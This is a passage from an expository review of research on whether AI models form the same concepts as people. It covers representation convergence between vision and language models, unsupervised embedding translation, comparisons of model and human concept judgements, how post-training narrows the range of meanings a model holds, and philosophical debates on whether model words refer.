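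The percentages depend on the method. Overlap fell as the autoencoders grew and rose with longer training. Earlier researchers, using smaller autoencoders of another type, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. The result shows that the same activity can be divided into features in several useful ways. It doesn't show that the language models had unstable concepts, because each pair of autoencoders was trained on the activity of a single, unchanging model.

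If two autoencoders find only 30% of the same features in one network, a 25% overlap between two different networks would be weak evidence that the networks differ. Comparisons between models therefore need such a baseline, just as comparisons between people do.

### The hypothesis of a common representation

Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models become more capable, they converge on the same representation, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. In their analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation is a statistical model of the world that produced both.

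They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves it fewer options. Larger models can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

For one family of models, Huh and colleagues turn the idea into a proof about a simplified world. These models learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data, the similarity they assign to two observations, a and b, approaches

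log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. Suppose that rain occurs in 10% of moments, umbrellas occur in 5%, and both occur in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.5% of moments, so the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. A film and a diary that both recorded every event would contain the same ratio, and models trained on either would find rain and umbrellas equally similar.

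The proof requires each event to correspond to exactly one observation of each kind, with nothing left out, but someone writing a real diary may mention the rain and omit the umbrella. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey the experience of a total solar eclipse and that no picture plainly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models can converge only as far as their data contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

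To measure convergence in real models, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. An item with three matches scored 0.3. The final score is the average over all items. It would be 1 if the neighbours always matched, and about 0.01 if they were picked at random.

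Language models that predicted text better generally had higher similarity scores with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak ones did. But the best score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that on average the two shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

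### What the later tests found

Some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Two unrelated sets of embeddings look more similar, by many measures, when each embedding contains more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a good match by luck.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They recomputed the best match many times with shuffled captions and took as a threshold the score that luck rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

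(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If a pair of models scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.20.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, each combining a language model from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA or LLaMA families with a vision model such as DINOv2 or CLIP. Scores on one standard measure, which compares the models' whole tables of similarities, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

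Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 varied pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. Among millions of pictures, a vision model's closest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. When the search for the ten closest neighbours covered 15 million items instead of 1,024, the share of neighbours the two models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance.

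Pairs of vision models still agreed with each other in larger collections, and so did pairs of language models. Agreement between vision and language models also held up when Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the closest ten. They conclude that pictures and text lead models to the same broad categories but different arrangements within each category. When they repeated the original test with more recent models, they found that better language models no longer matched vision models more closely.

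Two further groups disagree about whether models share anything beyond neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links, like the shortest road network that joins every town. For the three words in the earlier example, Ann's tree links "photon" to "wave" and "wave" to "cat". Cleo's links "photon" to "cat" and "cat" to "wave". They share one link of two, although they don't agree on the nearest neighbour of any word. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for size. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The paper takes this as evidence that models converge on a large-scale structure of relations as well as on neighbours.

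However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. They also question the evidence against convergence, because the correction used by Gröger and colleagues applies to the best match among all layers and can itself remove a trend. In the first LLaMA family, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues applied the correction at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question.

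They also argue that the drop Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and telling them apart requires finer distinctions. Both groups accept the numbers but disagree about how much agreement should count as convergence. Vision and language models have converged to some degree if sharing broad categories is enough, but not if they must also agree on which two cars are most alike.

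Models could also converge on something other than reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't prove that their common source is a single underlying world. Models may share biases in their data, and Huh and colleagues concede that developers often try to build systems that imitate people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models converge to.

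### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, a computer might be able to translate one model's embeddings into the other's without knowing which belong together, as Goldstone and Rogosky did with small conceptual systems. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, achieved this with a method called vec2vec. They took a million embeddings from each of two models, and no text was in both sets. Vec2vec converts each embedding into a common space and from there into either model's format. During training, it has to satisfy four conditions:

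- A translated embedding should look like a genuine one from the second model. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and vec2vec learns to fool it.
- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own format should return unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the second model's format and back should also return unchanged.
- Texts that were similar to each other before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

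The first condition isn't enough by itself. A translation that swapped every text about cats with one about cooking could still produce a realistic collection of embeddings. When Jha and colleagues removed either the third or the fourth condition for one pair of models, the share of correct translations fell from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues counted a translation as correct if the closest of 8,192 candidate embeddings was the second model's embedding of the same text. In the 20 directions of translation between five text models (Granite, GTR, GTE, Stella and E5), 82% to 100% were correct. For models built on different underlying networks, a form of optimal transport like the one Kawakita used for colours got almost none right. Jha and colleagues conclude that text models share a structure that a computer can discover and use. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could therefore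 recover parts of the original texts. For some pairs of models, the translations revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. Translations of medical records from GTR to E5 were correct only 1% of the time, and those to and from CLIP, which had learned partly from images, between 0% and 72% of the time. The method also needed many examples. Only 1% of the translations were correct when it had 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, compared with 81% when it had 50,000.

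The five text models all learned from large collections of text with similar training goals, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems with different experience. Finding the right text among 8,192 is also easier than finding it among millions, where many texts are nearly the same. Vec2vec is strong evidence that similar models organise text in similar ways, but finding out whether people organise it this way requires data from people.

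### Comparing models with people

An early sign that models and people form similar concepts is that language models trained only on text place colour words roughly as far apart as people perceive the colours to be. Huh and colleagues reproduced this finding.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana. Choosing the banana implies that the hammer and the saw are the most similar pair. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures of them.

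The study covered 1,854 objects, which form more than a billion possible groups of three. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements, less than half a per cent of a complete set. They used a statistical method to give each object 66 numbers, chosen to predict the judgements. Many of these numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how closely an object relates to animals or food. The numbers grouped the objects much as numbers derived from human judgements do, and they also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts of objects have fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

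The 66 numbers summarise a model's choices, so they don't reveal how it represents objects internally. A model could also choose the banana because it has read many sentences about tools, without having anything like a person's experience of using a hammer. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at such experience directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience what the word stands for through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot.

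The models matched people best on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement, less well on qualities involving the senses, and least well on those involving movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on questions related to vision. This suggests that the gap depends partly on what models learn from, though the models trained on images differed from the others in other ways too.

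In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings instead of answers. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychological studies, including the one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They grouped the items by their embeddings in models from families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT, and the groups matched the human categories well above chance. But how close an item's embedding was to that of its category name was only weakly related to how typical people find the item. For example, a model could place robins and penguins among the birds without placing robins noticeably closer to "bird", even though people find robins more typical.

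Shani and colleagues think the models compress information more aggressively than people do and lose such distinctions. They may instead have measured the wrong part of the model. An embedding of a single word out of context may not contain everything the model can use, and a model might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird.

All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems are much more capable, and their sensory and motor ratings, or their typicality judgements, may have improved. Koepke and colleagues' test of recent language models shows that better performance does not necessarily bring a closer match to vision models, but it involved no human judgements.

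### Learning without one sense

People who have been blind from birth still learn words like "sparkle", so comparing them with sighted people can show how much a concept depends on sight. *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) describes a 2019 study in which Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how similar in meaning various verbs are. For verbs such as "sparkle" and "blink", the two groups gave much the same answers. Other researchers then showed that a language model predicted these answers well, and suggested that both groups had learned the relations between such verbs from hearing similar language.

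Bao and Hasson reanalysed the ratings of 24 blind and 20 sighted people for 119 verbs in seven groups, such as verbs of motion, touch and acquiring knowledge. They used GloVe, an older model that gives each word a single embedding of 300 numbers. For each group of verbs, a computer selected the numbers that best predicted the blind participants' average ratings, and then did the same for the sighted participants. If both selections contained the same numbers, Bao and Hasson inferred that the two groups relied on similar information. They measured the overlap as

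2 × shared numbers / (numbers in first selection + numbers in second selection)

after cutting the longer selection to the length of the shorter one. For verbs about giving off light, the overlap was 0.89, which means that 49 of 55 numbers were the same. It was much lower for verbs of motion, such as "float" and "strut", and for verbs about acquiring knowledge, such as "notice" and "examine".

Bao and Hasson also tested what kind of information the selected numbers carried. For motion verbs, the numbers selected for the blind group better predicted social and cognitive qualities of other words. For knowledge verbs, those selected for the sighted group carried more information of every kind. The sighted group's numbers for knowledge verbs also overlapped with the numbers for verbs of seeing (0.42), while the blind group's showed almost no overlap (0.04). Sighted people may therefore associate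 noticing or examining something with looking at it more strongly than blind people do.

These differences are less certain than the similarity for "sparkle". Bedny and colleagues also collected ratings from a separate group of sighted people. For motion verbs, this group's ratings correlated at 0.75 with the other sighted participants' ratings and at 0.72 with the blind participants' ratings, so the groups' actual judgements barely differed. A group of 15 verbs has only 105 pairs, and several different selections from 300 numbers may predict 105 ratings about equally well, much as different autoencoders can describe the same network. The selection for knowledge verbs contained 25 numbers for the blind group and 126 for the sighted group. When Bao and Hasson left out one verb at a time, the averages were 74 and 84, so the large contrast depended on which verbs they included.

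Blindness is also only a partial comparison for a language model trained on text alone, because a blind person can still walk, hold a spinning top and hear a crowd react to fireworks. The results show that people can learn how visual words relate to each other without sight, but not that they could do so without any senses.

### Matching the average person

Most of these comparisons use ratings or choices combined over many people, which removes individual differences. A score for how well a model matches the average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people match one another. For a large group, if the model has no special resemblance to any individual,

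match with one person = match with the average × √(match between two people)

Suppose two people's typicality ratings correlate at 0.45, as in the example used to explain Rosch's results. A model whose ratings correlate with the average at 0.9 will then correlate with a typical individual at 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.60, so it will predict that person's ratings better than another person would. Even a model that correlates with the average at only 0.6 will correlate with an individual at about 0.40, almost as well as another person does.

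Neither result would show that the model has the same conception as any particular person. If half the population rates a penguin's heaviness at 1 out of 7 and the other half at 7, a model that answers 4 matches the average but not any person's rating. Marti and colleagues found that people's judgements about penguins fall into several groups, so a test should compare the model with each group and report how closely members of the same group agree with one another.

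## Whose meaning should a machine learn when people differ?

When groups of people understand a word differently, no single answer from a model can match all of them. Its developers have to pick a group, combine the groups or build a model that adapts to each user. They may make this choice without noticing, for example when they label training data by majority vote.

### Concepts before values

Value alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that act according to human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that developers must first align a system's concepts with people's. People express their values in terms of concepts, so a rule such as "don't endanger pedestrians" is of little use to a system whose concepts differ from theirs. Rane and colleagues attribute the death of a jaywalking pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber to the system's failure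 to understand that people cross roads away from crosswalks. They also cite an image classifier that learned to associate the label "wolf" with snow in the background.

Differences in concepts can cause trouble between people too. A young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a wide one will believe that the tall glass holds more. Both may want to share the juice fairly but disagree about what is fair. The adult can resolve this without adopting the child's idea of quantity. She only has to know how the glasses look to the child. The example therefore supports the claim that a system must understand people's concepts, but leaves open whether it should adopt them.

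Rane and colleagues argue that people can align their values with each other more easily than with machines because people already share so much of how they see the world. They want AI systems to meet the standard expected of "a reasonable human agent". To set this standard for "apple", researchers could find out when children learn to recognise, bite and name apples, and how many adults think of a red one or a green one. A model would need at least as much in common with people as people have with each other. Someone from a region without apples might fall short of this standard, but could explain that in conversation. The approach works for apples, but it doesn't resolve cases where two reasonable people understand "harm" differently. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that people often have different notions of complex concepts such as love and democracy.

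### A wrong inference from correct observations

A companion study, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), states the argument mathematically. It examines inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what a person wants from what she does. The usual methods assume that the person sees the situation as it is and plans almost perfectly.

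In one example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. A computer that observes her path correctly but assumes she knew the building was unlocked will wrongly infer that she prefers fast food.

The usual method applies Bayes' rule to the preference alone (∝ means "is proportional to"):

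P(preference | path) ∝ P(path | preference, real map) × P(preference)

Rane and colleagues infer the preference together with the person's own map of the situation, which they call her construal:

P(preference, her map | path) ∝ P(path | preference, her map) × P(preference, her map)

Suppose the computer records three trips. On the first, the street leads to both places and Alice goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in the closed courtyard and she goes to the fast-food place. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both, she chooses her favorite 90% of the time. If she knows about the unlocked building, the three choices have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. If the computer started with equal probabilities for the two preferences, it now calculates a 90% probability that she prefers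 fast food.

The second method also accounts for the possibility that she doesn't know about the building. In that case she had no choice on the last two trips, so only the first is informative, and the probabilities are 0.9 for the bakery and 0.1 for fast food. If the computer gives equal weight to her knowing and not knowing, the totals are 0.909 for the bakery and 0.181 for fast food, which makes it 83% likely that she prefers the bakery. This result depends on the first trip. From the other two alone, the computer would give the bakery only a 36% chance, because it couldn't tell whether she disliked the bakery or didn't know the way in.

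Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't notice that they could pass through light-coloured notches in the blocks. They also derived an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores the person's map. The limit is proportional to the mismatch between the two maps and to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to a reward now. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misjudgement of someone's map could matter far more when that person plans far ahead.

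The researchers then showed the walkers' paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had noticed the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. In the hard one, where the walker resembled Alice, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that inferred both preference and map, and at 0.76 with those of the program that inferred only the preference, though each correlation rests on just four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason this way when they know what to look for.

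Alice knows what a building is and what it means for a door to be unlocked, but she lacks a fact, so her case concerns her conception of the city more than her concepts. The study is better evidence that a learner has to model people's beliefs than that it has to share their concepts. Its programmers also knew in advance which feature a walker might miss. Outside a maze, as Rane and colleagues concede, a person could miss countless features. In an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, a robot that makes coffee may have to learn that its user cares about the brand, the angle of the cup and the cup's distance from obstacles. If the designers build in the wrong list of features, the robot may misinterpret the user's instructions.

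### Three meanings of "harm"

Suppose 40% of a model's users understand harm as bodily injury, 35% as suffering and 25% as a lasting setback to someone's life. They all read the same three cases.

| Case | Injury (40%) | Suffering (35%) | Setback (25%) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a painful bruise that heals in a week | harm | harm | no harm | harm (75%) |
| organ damage that nobody feels but that shortens a life | harm | no harm | harm | harm (65%) |
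| a humiliation that ends a career | no harm | harm | harm | harm (60%) |

A model that learns the most common meaning, injury, matches 40% of users on all three cases. The other 60% each disagree with it about two cases, so 40% of its answers are wrong on average. A model that learns the majority vote on each case will call all three harm. Only a third of its answers are wrong, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose it, even though no user agrees with all three answers.

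### Majority, distribution, person or question

Learning the most common meaning of a word takes few resources and makes a model predictable, since everyone gets the same answer. But the errors all affect the same people. Someone in the minority who understands "harm" as a setback will find the model wrong whenever the difference matters, and she may be in the minority for other words too.

A model can instead learn the whole distribution. If it picks a meaning at random for each answer, in proportion to how many people use that meaning, it will match a random user's meaning only 34.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²), compared with 40% if it always used the most common one. The distribution is more useful when the model reports it, for example by telling a school that about 60% of people would call the humiliation harmful. This helps someone writing a policy for many people, but is less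 helpful to a user who wants to know whether her own message will do harm as she understands it.

To match that user, the model has to infer what she means. If she has described a humiliation as harmful, it can rule out "injury", and the chance that she means "suffering" rises from 35% to 58% (35 / 60). Real evidence is less clear-cut, as shown by research on annotators, the people who label texts for models to learn from, for example by rating how offensive the texts are. Some researchers now try to predict each annotator's ratings instead of a single correct rating. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of program for this task and found that they are generally better at predicting people who tend to agree with others. So personal models work least well for the users whom a majority model already serves badly.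 People who had rated more texts weren't significantly easier to predict.

Personal details may not help much either. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models facts about participants in psychology experiments, such as their age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This hardly changed how well the models predicted each person's responses, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small. A record of how someone has used "harm" might help more than her age, but the study didn't test that. Using personal meanings also has a social drawback, because two colleagues who ask the same model whether a plan is harmful could get opposite answers and not know why.

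The remaining option is to ask the user. With only three possible meanings, the model could first ask whether the humiliation is harm. If she says no, she must mean injury. If she says yes, asking about the bruise separates the other two meanings. This takes an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 questions for one word. It would take more questions to choose among the ten to thirty variants of a word that Marti and colleagues estimated, and nobody has a complete list of them.

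Users also find it hard to say what they mean. In an example from *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026), a user asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. She imagines bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that the poster is too childish, the system may change the colours when the cartoons were the problem. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system state how it interpreted the request, so that she can correct the interpretation directly. She could also offer an example or a comparison, such as "more like a children's museum than a birthday party". The exchange can end when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. The paper illustrates its framework with examples, so how much effort the framework would save users remains to be tested.

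A model that has learned the distribution of meanings can ask fewer questions. All three groups would call a permanent and painful spinal injury harm, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The model needs to identify the user's group only when the groups would give different answers.

### What training does to the range of meanings

All of these options except the first require a model that can represent more than one understanding of a word. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as they want, which is called post-training. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to give answers that people prefer. A variant uses another model's preferences instead.

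In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether such alignment training reduces conceptual diversity, or how much individuals' understandings vary. They simulated populations by giving a model different prompts, such as descriptions of imaginary people, or by making its choice of words more random. In one task, each of 150 simulated people twice named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. As in the human studies, the researchers compared each person's two answers with other people's. Humans scored 15.8 on their measure of individual differences, and no model scored close to that.

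The other task used Marti and colleagues' questions about finches and politicians, with the same clustering method. In the human data, the average probability that a word stood for more than one concept was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. A few models without alignment training reached the human level. Alignment training lowered the probability by about eight percentage points on average and also reduced diversity in the colour task. The main exceptions were models from the Gemma family. Prompts made of unrelated or scrambled text increased the variety of answers more than descriptions of imaginary people did, which suggests that much of the variety was noise.

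Murthy and colleagues' study was small, comparing five pairs of models that each had 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They had to leave out some models that gave too many invalid answers. Only one pair tested training on human preferences, and its version without preference training was left out of both tasks, so every complete pair tested training on another model's preferences.

Later results are mixed. Binz and colleagues assembled about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and tested how well models predicted them. Post-trained models nearly always predicted the responses less well than the models they were made from. The average effects were small, from 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the kind of post-training, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. However, a model trained further on human responses predicted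 people better, even in new experiments.

By contrast, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that two common kinds of post-training brought models' representations of concepts closer to human ones, though few models were available for the comparison. The two findings are compatible with a loss of diversity, because the study compared each model with one set of human representations, and a model can move closer to a typical person while its answers become less varied.

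Less varied answers matter mainly if a model also can't adopt another understanding on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability with values instead of word meanings. They trained copies of three models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas, such as those where an individualist and a collectivist would act differently. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer the other side would give.

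If this also happens with word meanings, asking users what they mean will be pointless, because the model won't be able to apply the answer. But the damage may be reversible. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained one of the models to identify each side's answers, its success at both tasks rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its default view. They made the original training one-sided on purpose, whereas developers of public models combine many goals, so the loss in public models may be smaller.

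The mathematics of RLHF explains how a slight majority can become a near monopoly. If answers that express one view earn a reward that is higher by Δ, ideal training multiplies the odds of that view by

exp(βΔ)

where β is larger the more freely training lets the model depart from its starting point. Suppose two views start out equally likely and Δ is 0.1. With β at 10, the favoured view reaches 73%. With β at 50, it reaches 99.3%.

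Dierking and colleagues propose a penalty for departing from a target mix of views. In their analysis, the share of each view is then proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary training had left the three meanings of "harm" at 98%, 1% and 1%, and the target was 40%, 35% and 25%, an α of 0.5 would give about 85%, 8% and 7%. An α of 0.9 would give 51%, 28% and 21%. In a preliminary experiment, a practical version of the method moved a model's views on one value closer to the target while rewarding it for its stance on another. The researchers haven't yet established whether this preserves the ability to adopt other views, and someone still has to choose the target. Copying the population is one option, and giving each meaning an equal share is another.

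### When there is a standard to follow

For many words, copying the user's conception would be a mistake, because the model would copy the user's errors too. If Burge's patient asked whether his arthritis had spread to his thigh, a model that had copied his conception would say that it might have. He needs the doctors' concept, which on an externalist view is also the one he is asking about. A novelist who wants to know whether entangled particles can carry messages needs the physicists' answer, and a tenant who asks whether her landlord's letters amount to harassment may need to know what a court would say.

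The model should still keep track of what the user believes. The successful learner in the 2023 study by Rane and colleagues keeps Alice's map separate from the real one. It needs her map to infer that she wants to go to the bakery, and the real map to tell her about the unlocked building. A learner that adopted her map would take her to the fast-food place. Likewise, a model that identifies the patient's mistake can explain that arthritis affects joints and then help him find out what is wrong with his thigh.

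Public standards don't settle every case. Physicists agree on how to calculate with the wave function but not on what it is, so a model that follows the experts has to report their disagreement. Courts sometimes follow ordinary usage, as the United States Supreme Court did when it classed the tomato as a vegetable. A word can also have a public standard in one setting and none in another. A safety regulation may define "harm" precisely, but when a woman asks whether she harmed her sister by moving abroad, there is no public standard to correct her meaning against. The model could ask whether she means her sister's feelings or how her sister's life has gone since.

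## How could one tell that a machine means what a person means?

A model that asks a user what she means by "harm" may still apply her answer in ways she wouldn't. She will notice if it disagrees with her about a case they discuss. Even if it has agreed with her about every case so far, she needs some other reason to think that it understands the word as she does and will agree about the next one.

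### Agreement on familiar cases

The simplest test is to have the model apply a word to many cases and compare its answers with people's. The image classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with snow shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose every picture shows either a wolf or a husky, on either snow or grass.

| Picture | Correct answer | Answer of a classifier that detects only snow |
|---|---|---|
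| wolf on snow | wolf | wolf |
| husky on grass | not a wolf | not a wolf |
| wolf on grass | wolf | not a wolf |
| husky on snow | not a wolf | wolf |

If 95% of the test pictures are of the first two kinds, the classifier will score 95%, and a researcher who doesn't sort the errors by background may take them for noise. If all the pictures are of the first two kinds, it will score 100%.

Even a perfect score supports conclusions only about cases like those tested. A model that disagreed with people on 1% of cases would have about a 5% chance of agreeing with them on all 300 randomly chosen cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 agreements in a row are good evidence that the model disagrees with people on fewer than 1% of cases, as long as future cases come from the same source. If that source contained no wolves on grass, the test provides no evidence about whether the model would agree with people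 on those.

Researchers can look for cases where a rival concept would give a different answer, but first they have to think of the rival. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of case and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into wolves and everything else. Each kind the researchers test rules out half of the remaining ways. After seven tests, two ways are left, and they differ on the eighth kind. With twenty features, there are over a million kinds of case. Most of the possible concepts are bizarre, and a learner that favours simple rules is unlikely to form them. But favouring simple rules would not stop it from learning "snow" instead of "wolf", because "snow" is no more complicated.

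Some rival interpretations of a word might fit the results of every test. As Rane and colleagues recount, Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't distinguish these meanings, because whenever one of these things is present, the others are too. Quine thought that asking how many gavagai there are wouldn't settle the question either, because the linguist could always keep any of the three translations by translating the counting words differently.

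Rane and colleagues conclude that speaking a language fluently doesn't establish that two speakers share its concepts. They also think machines should meet a higher standard of proof than people. Two people have similar bodies and experiences, so it's unlikely that one means snow by "wolf". A researcher can't make the same assumption about a classifier that has only processed labelled pictures.

### Where a model's words come from

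Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never come across a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only because the castaways read a meaning into it.

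Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the castaways never notice the change, so the only remaining question is whether the octopus's signals refer to anything.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) answers a similar argument with the externalism of Putnam and Saul Kripke. Suppose a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the shape of the same sentence, the tracks would not be about anyone. Luke knows almost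 nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. The name refers to Peano when Luke uses it because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A language model also gets its words from people. Each "Peano" in its training text has a history that leads back to the man, even if nothing in the model records that history. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a model's words can refer even if it has no experience of the world, provided it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They see some evidence that models do belong in the ordinary way they converse, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

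One reason for doubt is that speakers may have to intend to use a word as their community does. Luke plausibly has this intention, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention could require very little, because children refer to things without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the objection. A person can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so externalism shows that reference doesn't require knowledge, but reference may still require intention.

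Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through text on a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent someone's words from referring to things in it. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out of the chamber, so a sceptic can reply that he has the intentions that a model may lack.

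Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), also argue on externalist grounds that AI systems can refer to things, though they think the standard theories are too centred on human beings to apply unchanged. They hold that relations to the outside world, not the speaker's internal computations, determine what a word is about. If so, inspecting a model's activity could not by itself show what its words refer to.

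Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for more than a link to a community. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: connecting a representation to the world, to the senses and movement, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to a store of facts. They argue that only a connection to the world solves the octopus's problem, since the others connect representations to more representations. Adding cameras wouldn't automatically help, because even a model that learned from perfect recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done would still only be learning to predict the next piece of a recording. It also wouldn't be enough for the model's representations to have the same structure as the things they represent, because such matches are too easy to find.

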